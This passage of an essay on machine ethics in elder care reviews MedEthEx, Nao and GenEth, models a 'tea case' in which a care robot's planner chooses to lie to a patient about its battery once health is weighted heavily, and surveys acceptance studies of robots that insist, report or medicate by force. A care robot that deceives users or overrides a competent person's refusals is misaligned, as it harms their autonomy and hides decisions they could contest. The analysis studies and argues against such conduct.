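The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wanted machines to settle such conflicts by a principle that people could inspect. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers when a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, but cannot force the treatment on the patient.

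MedEthEx scores each action on three duties (nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy), using whole numbers from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. Accepting a patient's refusal scores +2 for autonomy if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, while trying again to change the patient's mind always scores −1. The training set had four cases. Here the harm and benefit at stake range from 0 to 2.

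| The patient refuses | Harm | Benefit | Fully autonomous? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | 2 | 2 | Yes | Accept |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about it | 0 | 1 | No | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he is convinced he has no cancer | 1 | 1 | No | Try again |
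| Safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, probably because he is depressed | 0 | 2 | No | Try again |

The answers came from a bioethics book and the project's own ethicist, whose views the researchers describe as reflecting a general consensus. The program generalised from them by *inductive logic programming*, a method that learns logical rules from true and false examples. "Accepting is better than trying again" is a true example in the antibiotic case, and the reverse is a false one. The program starts with a rule so general that it covers every example, then tightens it until it covers all the true examples and none of the false ones. According to the resulting principle, one action is better than another if at least one of these conditions holds:

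- It is better for autonomy by at least 3 points.
- It is worse by at most 1 point for nonmaleficence, 3 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy.
- It is better for nonmaleficence by at least 1 point and worse for autonomy by at most 2.
- It is better for beneficence by at least 3 points and worse for autonomy by at most 2.

Under the principle, the health worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or beneficence severely. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases. The worker should accept all nine fully autonomous refusals and two of the others, and try again in the remaining seven cases.

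*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes MedEthEx as choosing the action with the largest weighted sum of duties. Its principle works differently, because no set of positive weights gives the right answer in both the antibiotic and chemotherapy training cases. In the antibiotic case, the right answer is to accept, which is 3 points better for autonomy and 4 points worse for each of the other two duties. Autonomy's weight would therefore have to be more than 4/3 of the other two weights combined. In the chemotherapy case, the right answer is to try again, which is 2 points worse for autonomy and 2 points better for each of the other duties, so autonomy's weight would have to be less than the other two combined.

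But this result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal earned +8 instead of +2, weights of 2 for nonmaleficence, 1 for beneficence and 1.5 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 answers. A large enough score can have the same effect as a rule, as long as no opposing score can exceed 2.

The principle can also contradict itself outside the 18 cases. Suppose a patient is equally happy with two treatments. Treatment A scores 2 points better on nonmaleficence, and treatment B scores 4 points better on beneficence. A is better under the third condition, but B is better under the fourth. Anderson and colleagues expect people to refine the principle when a new case exposes an error like this. A health worker who received both recommendations would notice the contradiction, but a robot acting alone might follow whichever condition it checked first.

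In MedEthEx, a fully autonomous decision also requires much more than capacity. The patient has to be sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears and values that are likely to change. Ruth's hip hurts, so her wish to stay in her chair might well score +1 instead of +2. At +1, if sitting puts her recovery at any risk of harm, the program will recommend trying again to persuade her. That is a mild form of pressure, similar to option B, the offer to walk with her. Attaching stronger measures to the same test would be much more worrying, because very few people in a rehabilitation ward are free of pain.

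### From advising to acting

*Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes putting a similar principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. Nao can walk up to the patient, hand over the medicine, talk, and email an overseer, typically a doctor. The overseer tells it when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could do, how long that harm would take to reach its maximum, how much good the medicine could do, and how soon that benefit would be lost. The robot recalculates its duty scores as time passes and reminds the patient once the scores favor reminding over staying quiet. It notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

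Suppose the harm from missing a heart tablet rises steadily to a maximum of 2 points after eight hours. It reaches 1 point after four hours, and if that is enough to trigger the rule, the robot emails the doctor then. Missing a vitamin pill does no harm and loses at most 1 point of benefit, so the robot accepts the refusal and never emails anyone.

Anderson and Anderson also state a different rule for Nao. The robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. They assume that the patient is competent, and they no longer require the refusal to be less than fully autonomous. MedEthEx would accept the religious patient's refusal of antibiotics, but under this rule Nao should keep reminding him and eventually email his doctor. The article was for general readers and may have simplified the rule.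 If it states the rule accurately, the Andersons moved from soft to hard paternalism when they moved from a program that advises people to a robot that acts.

They later built *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), a tool that helps ethicists work out such principles in any field. Suppose an ethicist tells it to accept one refusal of a painkiller but challenge another with the same scores. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature that distinguishes the cases, such as whether the patient knew about a side effect, or use a finer scale. This is an advantage over having a designer set weights alone, because the ethicist must state what they think makes the difference.

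To test the principles, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 questions about medicine reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without her, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. The Andersons had also used 60% of the questions to train the system, so much of the test measured whether other ethicists agreed with judgments the project had already made.

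The ethicists disagreed with the system most often about when to challenge a refusal of treatment. Anderson and Anderson are not very troubled by this, because they think autonomous systems are less likely to operate in such a sensitive area. But a robot that decides whether to press a patient about a refused tablet is already close to that area. In their article on Nao, they say machines shouldn't make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree.

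*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) applies its approach to both a simulated and a physical robot. The Andersons' scores for elder care distinguish between kinds of pressure. A reminder leaves the score for respect for autonomy unchanged, a warning lowers it by 1 point and notifying somebody lowers it by 2. Anderson and colleagues expect ethicists to reach a consensus because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. That may be true of lying and hitting, but it is less obvious for Ruth's tea, where she and her physiotherapist could disagree about a robot in exactly the same way as about a human helper.

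*Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) considers whether a "moral avatar" could enhance the autonomy of people who depend on care, and whether its designers would really be making its moral decisions. For MedEthEx, the answer to the second question is mixed, because people chose the duties, the scale and the answers to four cases, but the program generalised to the other 14.

### Bending a rule and fixing a limit

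A learned principle can still be wrong for a particular situation. *Implementing Pro-Social Rule Bending in an Elder-Care Robot Environment* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) draws on how considerate people treat rules. For example, a nurse may generally enforce visiting hours but let a daughter stay late on a bad night. The robot in the study likewise follows its rules in most situations but can temporarily bend one when the circumstances justify it. In simulations, Ramanayake and Nallur found that this upheld values such as autonomy better, without sacrificing beneficence. Like most of this research, the study did not test the robot with older people living with it.

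Suppose Ruth's robot has a rule to report any tablet she hasn't taken by noon, and she says she will take today's after lunch because it upsets her stomach if she hasn't eaten. Making an exception respects her decision and does her no harm. But a robot that may make exceptions to its rules to help people could also make one to the rule against lying to them. The designer therefore has to decide which rules allow exceptions, and for whose benefit.

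*Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) describes ElliQ, a companion robot for the home that can keep track of a user's medicines on its own and notify a caregiver if the user isn't feeling well. It can't access or manage financial data, even if the user asks it to. This limit will sometimes inconvenience a user who wants help with a gas bill, for example. But it is much less intrusive than stopping her from paying the bill, because it restricts only the robot and she can still pay another way.

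### Means short of force

These robots can pressure people in several ways, though none of them holds anyone down. The table gives an example of each kind of pressure for Ruth.

| Means | What the robot does | What Ruth can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tells her why the physiotherapist wants her to walk | Ignore it |
| Remind | Mentions the walk again at four o'clock | Ignore it, or switch the reminders off |
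| Nudge | Parks her walking frame beside the chair and suggests the walk before the tea | Say no, if she notices that she has a choice |
| Withhold help | Openly refuses to fetch the tea | Argue, or get it herself if she is able to |
| Report | Tells the physiotherapist that she didn't walk | Object, but not take the information back |
| Deceive | Pretends that its battery is low | Nothing until she finds out |

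Informing Ruth isn't paternalistic, and it may be necessary for her choice to be informed. Reminders are close to informing as long as she can turn them off. If she can't, the tenth reminder of the day pressures her by being unpleasant, and she may get up just to stop it.

A *nudge* changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or making one much harder or more expensive to take. A walking frame has to go somewhere, so putting it within reach is hard to object to. Other nudges depend on people's feelings about the robot. According to Sorell and Draper, engineers in the Care-O-bot project designed a simplified face on a tablet that shows "displeasure" when the user is impatient or too insistent. The aim is to maintain the social skills of people who see few others. Sorell and Draper think the design might have a therapeutic benefit even if the user doesn't much like it. But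 the robot feels no displeasure, and the nudge probably works better on people who half believe that it does, at which point it begins to resemble deception.

Withholding help is more serious when the person can't manage without it. If a robot refuses to bring tea, someone who can walk to the kitchen can make it themselves, but someone who can't has to go without. Withholding help can also make a person less safe. Louis's daughters-in-law take away his walking sticks to make him use a frame, and some participants in Jenkins and Draper's study worried that he would try to walk without either.

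Whether a robot may act against a person's wishes depends most on what she agreed to beforehand. Physiotherapists coax patients and sometimes push them harder than they like, and patients often accept this as part of the treatment. Sorell and Draper argue that a robot that refuses to do what its user could reasonably do for herself isn't necessarily working against her autonomy, and that whether it is may depend on what she agreed to when the robot arrived. If Ruth accepted a rule of "no tea before the first walk", a robot that refuses her tea until she has walked is carrying out her own plan. But she needs a way to cancel the rule, or an agreement she made when she felt optimistic could bind her for months.

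Reporting can also become acceptable when the person agrees to it. Marie might let the robot record her movements if she and the nurse look at the printout together. One carer in the focus groups thought this less invasive than having the robot contradict her. Reporting is hard to place on a single scale from mild to severe because it doesn't itself stop Ruth from doing anything, but it may lead her family to stop her later, and an unwanted report after a fall can also save her life.

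Deception is worse than an open refusal in that it keeps Ruth from contesting the robot's decision. If the robot says no, she can tell it that her hip is worse today, call the physiotherapist or return the robot to the shop. If it pretends that its battery is low, she doesn't know that anyone has made a decision, and the robot loses the chance to find out that it was wrong.

### The tea case: penalty or constraint?

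With comfort + *w* × health as the objective, the lie beats the offer to walk with Ruth once *w*, the comfort value of a health point, is above 1. A designer could respond by subtracting a penalty of *L* points from the open refusal (C) and the lie (D), because both override her decision. D then scores 4 + 6*w* − *L*, while the offer (B) still scores 7 + 3*w*. The lie wins when

4 + 6*w* − *L* > 7 + 3*w*, which means *w* > 1 + *L*/3.

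The robot starts to lie when *w* passes 3 if the penalty is 6, and when *w* passes 11 if the penalty is 30. A large enough weight on health will outweigh any fixed penalty. The robot never chooses to refuse openly, because refusing carries the same penalty as lying and still scores 2 points less.

If the designer knows *w*, a penalty can be enough. At *w* = 2, any penalty above 3 prevents the lie. But if Ruth later reads about what can go wrong after a hip fracture and raises *w* to 5, the robot may start to lie to her, although neither she nor the designer has decided that lying is now acceptable. A penalty of 3*w* would avoid this because it grows with the weight and exactly cancels what the planner gains from the extra health that the lie brings compared with the offer. It would therefore work much like a constraint.

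A constraint holds however large *w* becomes. The table shows how the robot's choice changes under each rule as *w* rises.

| Rule | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| No rule | Fetches the tea up to 1/3, offers the walk up to 1, then lies |
| Penalty of 6 on refusing and lying | Fetches up to 1/3, offers up to 3, then lies |
| Constraint against lying | Fetches up to 1/3, offers up to 5/3, then refuses openly |
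| Constraint against refusing and lying | Fetches up to 1/3, then offers |

The constraint against lying but not refusing fits the view that a robot may sometimes be firm with people as long as it is honest. Conly's argument could support it, and so could Jenkins and Draper's if the refusals were temporary. The constraint against both lying and refusing fits Sorell and Draper's framework, at least while the worst that can happen is minor harm and Ruth hasn't agreed to any refusals. The weight on health still has some influence under this constraint, because the robot can offer the walk instead of just fetching the tea.

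Neither constraint makes an exception for emergencies. To follow Sorell and Draper, the designer would have to lift the ban on interference when the expected harm passes some threshold. If the threshold were 50 health points, the 6 points at stake in a walk to the kitchen would not justify interference, but a suspected brain injury after a fall might. A small change in the robot's estimate, from 49 points to 51, could then determine whether it interferes, so it matters a great deal whether the robot can tell a bruise from a fracture.

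### When every option interferes

A constraint and a priority order give the same result in the ordinary tea case. If the robot's highest aim is not to override Ruth, and her well-being only breaks ties, it fetches the tea or offers the walk, just as it does under the constraint against refusing and lying. The two differ when every option involves some interference.

A robot may have to act against one of Ruth's wishes because her wishes conflict. On Monday she tells it not to bring her tea until she has walked to the kitchen, even if she asks for it. On Thursday she asks for tea and tells the robot not to mention walking. She has capacity on both days and hasn't cancelled the first instruction. Fetching the tea would go against what she said on Monday, offering to walk with her would go against what she said on Thursday, and refusing or lying would deny her the tea she is asking for now.

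If the robot is constrained never to break any of Ruth's competent instructions, it has no acceptable plan. It stops without telling her why, and she gets no tea, which leaves her no better off than if it had refused.

With a priority order, the robot always has a plan, but the plan depends on how the designer measures interference. If the planner records only whether an option interferes, all four options tie. Well-being then breaks the tie, and the robot lies to Ruth if *w* is above 1, even though respect for her decisions ranks first.

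The designer can avoid this by grading interference. Suppose that fetching the tea, which breaks Monday's instruction, and offering the walk, which breaks Thursday's, each count as 1, while refusing counts as 2 and lying as 3. The planner then considers only the first two, and fetches the tea if *w* is below 1/3 and offers the walk if it is above. If Thursday's instruction matters more, so that breaking it counts as 1.5, the robot fetches the tea at any weight. Ruth is the best person to decide which instruction should prevail, ideally on Monday, when she could tell the robot what to do if she changes her mind.

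A designer can also combine the two methods, with a constraint against lying and a graded priority order for everything else. The constraint against lying will seldom leave the robot without a plan, because the robot can nearly always refuse honestly. But a constraint against all interference leaves the robot without a plan whenever Ruth wants two things that conflict.

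## What do users, carers and the public accept?

A designer deciding how heavily to penalise interference with Ruth could ask the people who would live with the result. Researchers have questioned care-home residents, carers, relatives and the general public, usually by describing what a robot did and asking whether it acted well. Few respondents want a robot to force anything on a competent adult. They disagree more about what it may do short of force, and paid carers tend to defer less to the user's wishes than older people do.

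### Medicating a patient by force

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) began with interviews of 30 care home residents in southern Finland, aged 69 to 97. An interviewer read each of them a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates a patient. The most common reactions were aversion and fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over his life. Many residents focused so much on this loss that they forgot the nurse was a robot. A few of those who needed the most care reacted less strongly and supposed that they would get used to anything. This is poor evidence that they approved, because people may stop wanting what they don't expect to get, as when a care home resident stops wanting to go outside because nobody has time to take him.

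When the interviewer asked about a human nurse instead, the residents disagreed with each other. Some thought force from a human would be worse, because a human would know what she was doing. Many said a human could at least explain herself, or go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant.

The researchers then ran four experiments, with 1,883 people in the analyses. In the story, set in 2035, a doctor orders a nurse to make sure that a patient takes his medicine, because he might otherwise be in danger. The nurse, who is either a human or a robot, has information suggesting that the drug isn't absolutely necessary, and either forces the patient to take it or leaves him unmedicated. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, such as "morally right" and "inhumane", which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 7.

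| Where | People | What else varied | How far the robot scored below the human when both used force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish library | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 points |
| Online | 981 | Whether the nurse was good at the job | 0.58 if good, 0.68 if bad |
| Finnish library | 267 | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if he lived, 0.70 if he died |
| Online | 500 | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | Lower, with no significant difference between the doctors |

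Robot and human nurses scored about the same when they respected the refusal. The use of force mattered more than who used it. Laakasuo and colleagues report effect sizes as *partial eta squared*, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains once the other factors are set aside. Force explained between 3% and 17%, depending on the experiment, and the extra disapproval of a robot that used it explained between 2% and 6%.

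It is hard to tell what participants approved of, because the nurse in the story who respects the patient's refusal also disobeys a doctor, and the drug isn't strictly needed. Participants may have liked a robot that questioned a needless order, whatever they thought about respecting refusals. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people would judge the case of a patient who will probably die without the drug, like the religious patient in MedEthEx's training cases.

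Two further results suggest that a robot shouldn't simply do whatever gets the best ratings. Participants rated the nurse lower, whatever she had done, if the patient died of a sudden illness the next day, although the story didn't connect the death to her decision. They also preferred a human nurse who was bad at her job to obey the order and use force, by 0.35 points, but preferred a good nurse to disobey, even though the patient's refusal is equally valid in both cases. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people trust a poor nurse's judgement less and so want her to follow orders. They found no such reversal for robots.

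### Accepting a refusal or insisting

A later online experiment used a milder story. The 524 adults who took part, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, read about Lena, who is either a nurse or a nursing robot and looks after a woman at home. The woman has a physical illness but no cognitive problems, and she refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harms of not taking it, then either respects the woman's decision or tells her that she will have to take the medicine. Each participant read one of the eight resulting versions. The ratings again run from 1 to 7.

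| Rating of Lena | Respects the refusal | Insists | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | **5.16** | 4.54 | 0.082 |
| Warm | **4.88** | 3.39 | 0.246 |
| Competent | 4.83 | **5.14** | 0.016 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | **5.37** | 0.013 |

Participants thought it more acceptable for Lena to respect the refusal than to insist. They found her much warmer when she respected it, but slightly less competent and less trustworthy. Perhaps a nurse who insists seems to know what her patient needs and to care what happens. The difference in trust appeared only when Lena had talked about the benefits of the medicine (5.54 for insisting against 5.01 for respecting the refusal). The researchers hadn't predicted this, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a robot around it.

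A designer who wants people to "accept" a robot therefore has to choose which rating to raise. If she adds up the scores for warmth, competence and trustworthiness, respecting the refusal gains 1.49 points of warmth and loses 0.57 points on the other two together. It has the higher total unless competence and trustworthiness each count more than about 2.6 times as much as warmth. She can't determine from the ratings whether they should count that much. For a patient who has to decide whether to believe the robot's warnings, trustworthiness may well matter more than warmth.

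Unlike the Finnish participants, these people found the robot's conduct as acceptable as the human's, even when it insisted. This may be because Lena never touches the patient and the story ends without showing what happens if the patient keeps refusing. However, participants held the robot less responsible than the human (3.30 versus 4.44). Two thirds of the Finnish residents likewise blamed the doctor or the programmer for the robot's use of force. People who excuse the robot still expect someone to be held responsible for what it does.

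The researchers recruited participants through social networks and acquaintances, then excluded 317 of the 841 for incomplete or inattentive answers. Of the remaining 524, two thirds were women, most had a university education, and only about one in nine had ever needed care.

### What older people and carers would try first

In these experiments, people could only judge a decision that the nurse had already made, whereas in a discussion they can suggest alternatives. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2017) reports on 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK, with 123 older people, informal carers such as relatives, and paid carers. The groups discussed four invented users of the same robot. Marie resists moving about, and Louis keeps falling. Frank, 89, has one friend left to talk to about fishing, and his daughter wants the robot to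 steer him towards an online fishing forum. Nina, 70, has been irritable since her stroke. She shouts at her daughter and has driven away two cleaners, so her robot won't help her until she says please.

Participants mostly tried to avoid overruling anyone. The older people suggested compromises, the relatives relied on persuasion, and the paid carers talked about negotiation. One person would let Frank try the forum before he turned it down, and a paid carer wanted Marie to have some say over the timing of her exercise. Another participant would open the forum and pretend to have pressed the wrong button, hoping to interest Frank. That is a small deception, so people who favour persuasion may include tricks in it.

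The groups differed about what should happen when persuasion fails. The older people tended to think that the user's wishes should prevail, and the relatives expected that they might have to give in. The paid carers were less willing to give in, and one would tell Louis that they could support him at home only if he let the robot alert them to his falls. The carers also pointed out that spending extra time with one client makes the next one wait.

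Many participants doubted that a robot could persuade anybody, because a good carer explains, listens and rephrases, while a robot might just repeat itself until the user gives up. They wanted a human to do the persuading. They were also alarmed by the robot that withholds help from Nina, partly because she might come to harm. This counts against option C in the tea case, in which the robot openly refuses, at least for someone who can't fetch her own drink.

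Option B, the offer to walk with Ruth, comes closest to what the groups wanted, but Draper and Sorell warn that coaxing of the "let's do it together" kind can treat an adult like a child. Offering to walk with someone addresses her reason for avoiding the park if she is afraid of tripping, but not if she dislikes walking in the rain. Ruth's robot should therefore find out why she wants to stay in her chair before it offers to keep her company. If her hip hurts more than usual, she may need a call to the physiotherapist instead.

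### Falls, and who provides the robot

The groups made one clear exception to following the user's wishes. In every group, most people felt the robot should call for help after a fall even if the user had told it not to. They would give Louis time to get up, and one Dutch carer suggested an alarm once he had been in the same spot for ten minutes. He could choose the delay within narrow limits, and perhaps whom the robot calls, but he couldn't switch the alarm off. In a planner, this would be a constraint with an adjustable delay, though the groups didn't agree on how long the delay should be.

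They were much less willing to let the robot interfere with smoking, drinking or diet. Reminders to take prescribed medicine were relatively uncontroversial.

People also reasoned from the robot's role. Those who thought of it as a servant expected it to obey, while those who thought of it as a health worker found it odd that it should help Louis play online poker. Others assumed that the user had agreed to rules when the robot arrived and should keep to them. Many thought that an authority that pays for a robot could reasonably take it back from someone who won't cooperate with it. That argument wouldn't apply to Ruth if she had bought the robot herself, so findings about robots on loan may not apply to robots that people own.

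Draper and Sorell had already argued that autonomy should usually come first, and they concluded that the groups broadly agreed, except where someone risked serious harm. Their method made agreement more likely, because they wrote the four cases to bring out conflicts between six values they had chosen, then searched the transcripts for those values. They acknowledge that their choice of cases almost certainly biased the results. The participants disagreed with their framework about falls, giving safety more weight than it had, and this result is more informative because the method favoured agreement.

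### One nursing home, several points of view

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked people at a Swiss nursing home about a robot that would do a single task, reminding residents of therapy appointments and walking them there. They held interviews and two group discussions. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

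Suppose a resident tells the robot he isn't going to therapy today. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate him. All the groups agreed that it should then accept his refusal, which puts his autonomy above the care the others want for him. One therapist said the staff always try at least twice, and that the skill is in seeing when another sentence might help and when there is no chance. She doubted that a robot could recognise this. The caregivers and therapists also wanted the robot to tell them about a refusal so they could step in.

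They agreed less about the way back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, but the caregivers worried about falls and about having to search for lost residents. One caregiver said that some residents can't assess the danger, and that in this case "safety comes first." This is a narrower claim than a general rule that safety overrides autonomy. Such residents may lack the capacity to make this decision, and soft paternalism already allows some protection in that situation.

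One of the residents who preferred to go back alone didn't want to burden the robot. A robot could tell her that it doesn't get tired, and then ask again. Her answer might stay the same, but it would no longer depend on a mistaken belief about robots.

Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's choice and notify the staff. The robot then overrules no one, but a nurse may still intervene soon afterwards. Notifying the staff also conflicts with residents' wish that what they tell the robot stay confidential. Caregivers made an exception for information about residents' physical and mental condition. Zhong and Schmiedel would have the robot ask for the resident's consent before telling staff that she feels unwell.

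Changing a robot's design can sometimes reduce the conflict between safety and dignity. Zhong and Schmiedel describe work by Kim and colleagues, who asked caregivers and medical staff about a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. The medical staff were more concerned about dignity and about respecting a request to stop filming, while the caregivers thought they needed to keep watching. The developers then designed software that still monitors the person by analysing the movement of their joints, but does not store the camera's images, so nobody can look at them later.

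### Who controls the robot?

A robot can also reduce people's control without refusing a request. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people at an American university how much control they would feel they had over four versions of a household robot. Participants watched a 90-second video of a real robot at work, then used a five-point scale to answer six questions about each version, on topics such as control, predictability and responsibility.

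The researchers fitted a statistical model to the answers, with a robot that the user steers by remote control as the baseline. The sense of agency fell by 0.87 points when the robot acted on its own and by 2.00 points when a third party was involved. When both applied, it fell by 1.89 points, which is 0.98 less than the sum of the two separate effects.

| Robot | Acts on its own? | Who programs or steers it? | Estimated change |
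|---|---|---|---|
| User steers it | No | User | 0 |
| User teaches it by demonstration | Yes | User | −0.87 |
| Manufacturer programs it | Yes | Third party | −1.88 |
| Hired professional steers it remotely | No | Third party | −2.00 |

People can therefore feel largely in control of a robot that acts on its own, provided they taught it what to do. If this holds for Ruth, the rule "no tea before the first walk" would feel very different to her if she had taught it to the robot than if her physiotherapist had installed it, even though the robot would do the same thing each afternoon.

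Participants also ranked the four robots for household tasks, from watering plants to preparing a snack for a child with allergies. For riskier tasks, they put more weight on keeping control themselves. Their choice between a robot they had programmed and one that a professional steered depended on how much they trusted the professional.

This is compatible with the focus groups wanting the robot to take over when Louis was in serious danger, because the danger has a different source in each case. With the allergic child, people worry that the robot will make a mistake, so they want to check what it does. With Louis, they worry that he will lie on the floor for hours because the robot did as he asked. A designer who always gives the robot more freedom when risk is high, or always gives it less, will get one of these cases wrong.

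Yang and colleagues studied 21 people, a very small sample for conclusions about home care. Eighteen were women, all were aged 18 to 34, and most had little experience of robots. None lived with the robot they rated.

### Which planning choices can this inform?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns robots that people imagined after reading or hearing a short description. In the Swiss home, three residents saw a real robot demonstrate possible interactions, but only in a 90-minute workshop. Opinions may change with use. A reminder that seems considerate in a workshop may be maddening by the sixth week, and a robot that seems cold in a story may become familiar. The samples also leave out many of the people most likely to have a robot act against their wishes, especially those with advanced dementia. Draper and Sorell suggest a trial period at home, followed by a trial without the robot, so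 that the user knows what she would be giving up. Such a trial would be better evidence of what Ruth would accept than any survey of other people.

Surveys can help designers choose *defaults*, the settings a robot has until somebody changes them. Suppose that 40 out of 100 users want the robot to raise an alarm when they fall, 60 don't, and half of each group never change the settings. If the alarm is off by default, 20 people lack an alarm they wanted. If it is on, 30 people have one they didn't want. Fewer people get the wrong setting if the alarm is off, but it should be on if lacking a wanted alarm is more than 1.5 times as bad as having an unwanted one. A survey can estimate how many users want the alarm, but the designer still has to judge how much worse it is to spend a night on the floor than to have the robot make an unwelcome phone call.

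The evidence can also guide how readily the robot asks. In the tea case, asking was best when *p*, the chance that Ruth would rather walk, was between 1/5 and 6/7. If a wrong guess were twice as bad and the burden of asking stayed the same, the range would widen to between 1/10 and 13/14. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that people want more control when more is at stake. The therapist's practice of trying at least twice is a starting point for how often to encourage someone. Answers from similar users could provide a first estimate of *p*, which Ruth's own answers should then replace.

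Acceptance can't settle how much Ruth's recovery is worth to her, or whether the robot may lie to her about its battery. The people in these studies could say what they would accept for themselves, but they couldn't give up Ruth's right to decide for herself. Popular approval can also depend on things irrelevant to what is right, such as whether the patient happened to die the next day. Disapproval deserves more attention when it comes with a reason, as when the Finnish residents objected that a robot couldn't explain its orders. A designer can respond by making the robot give its reasons and by connecting the user with the person who gave the order.
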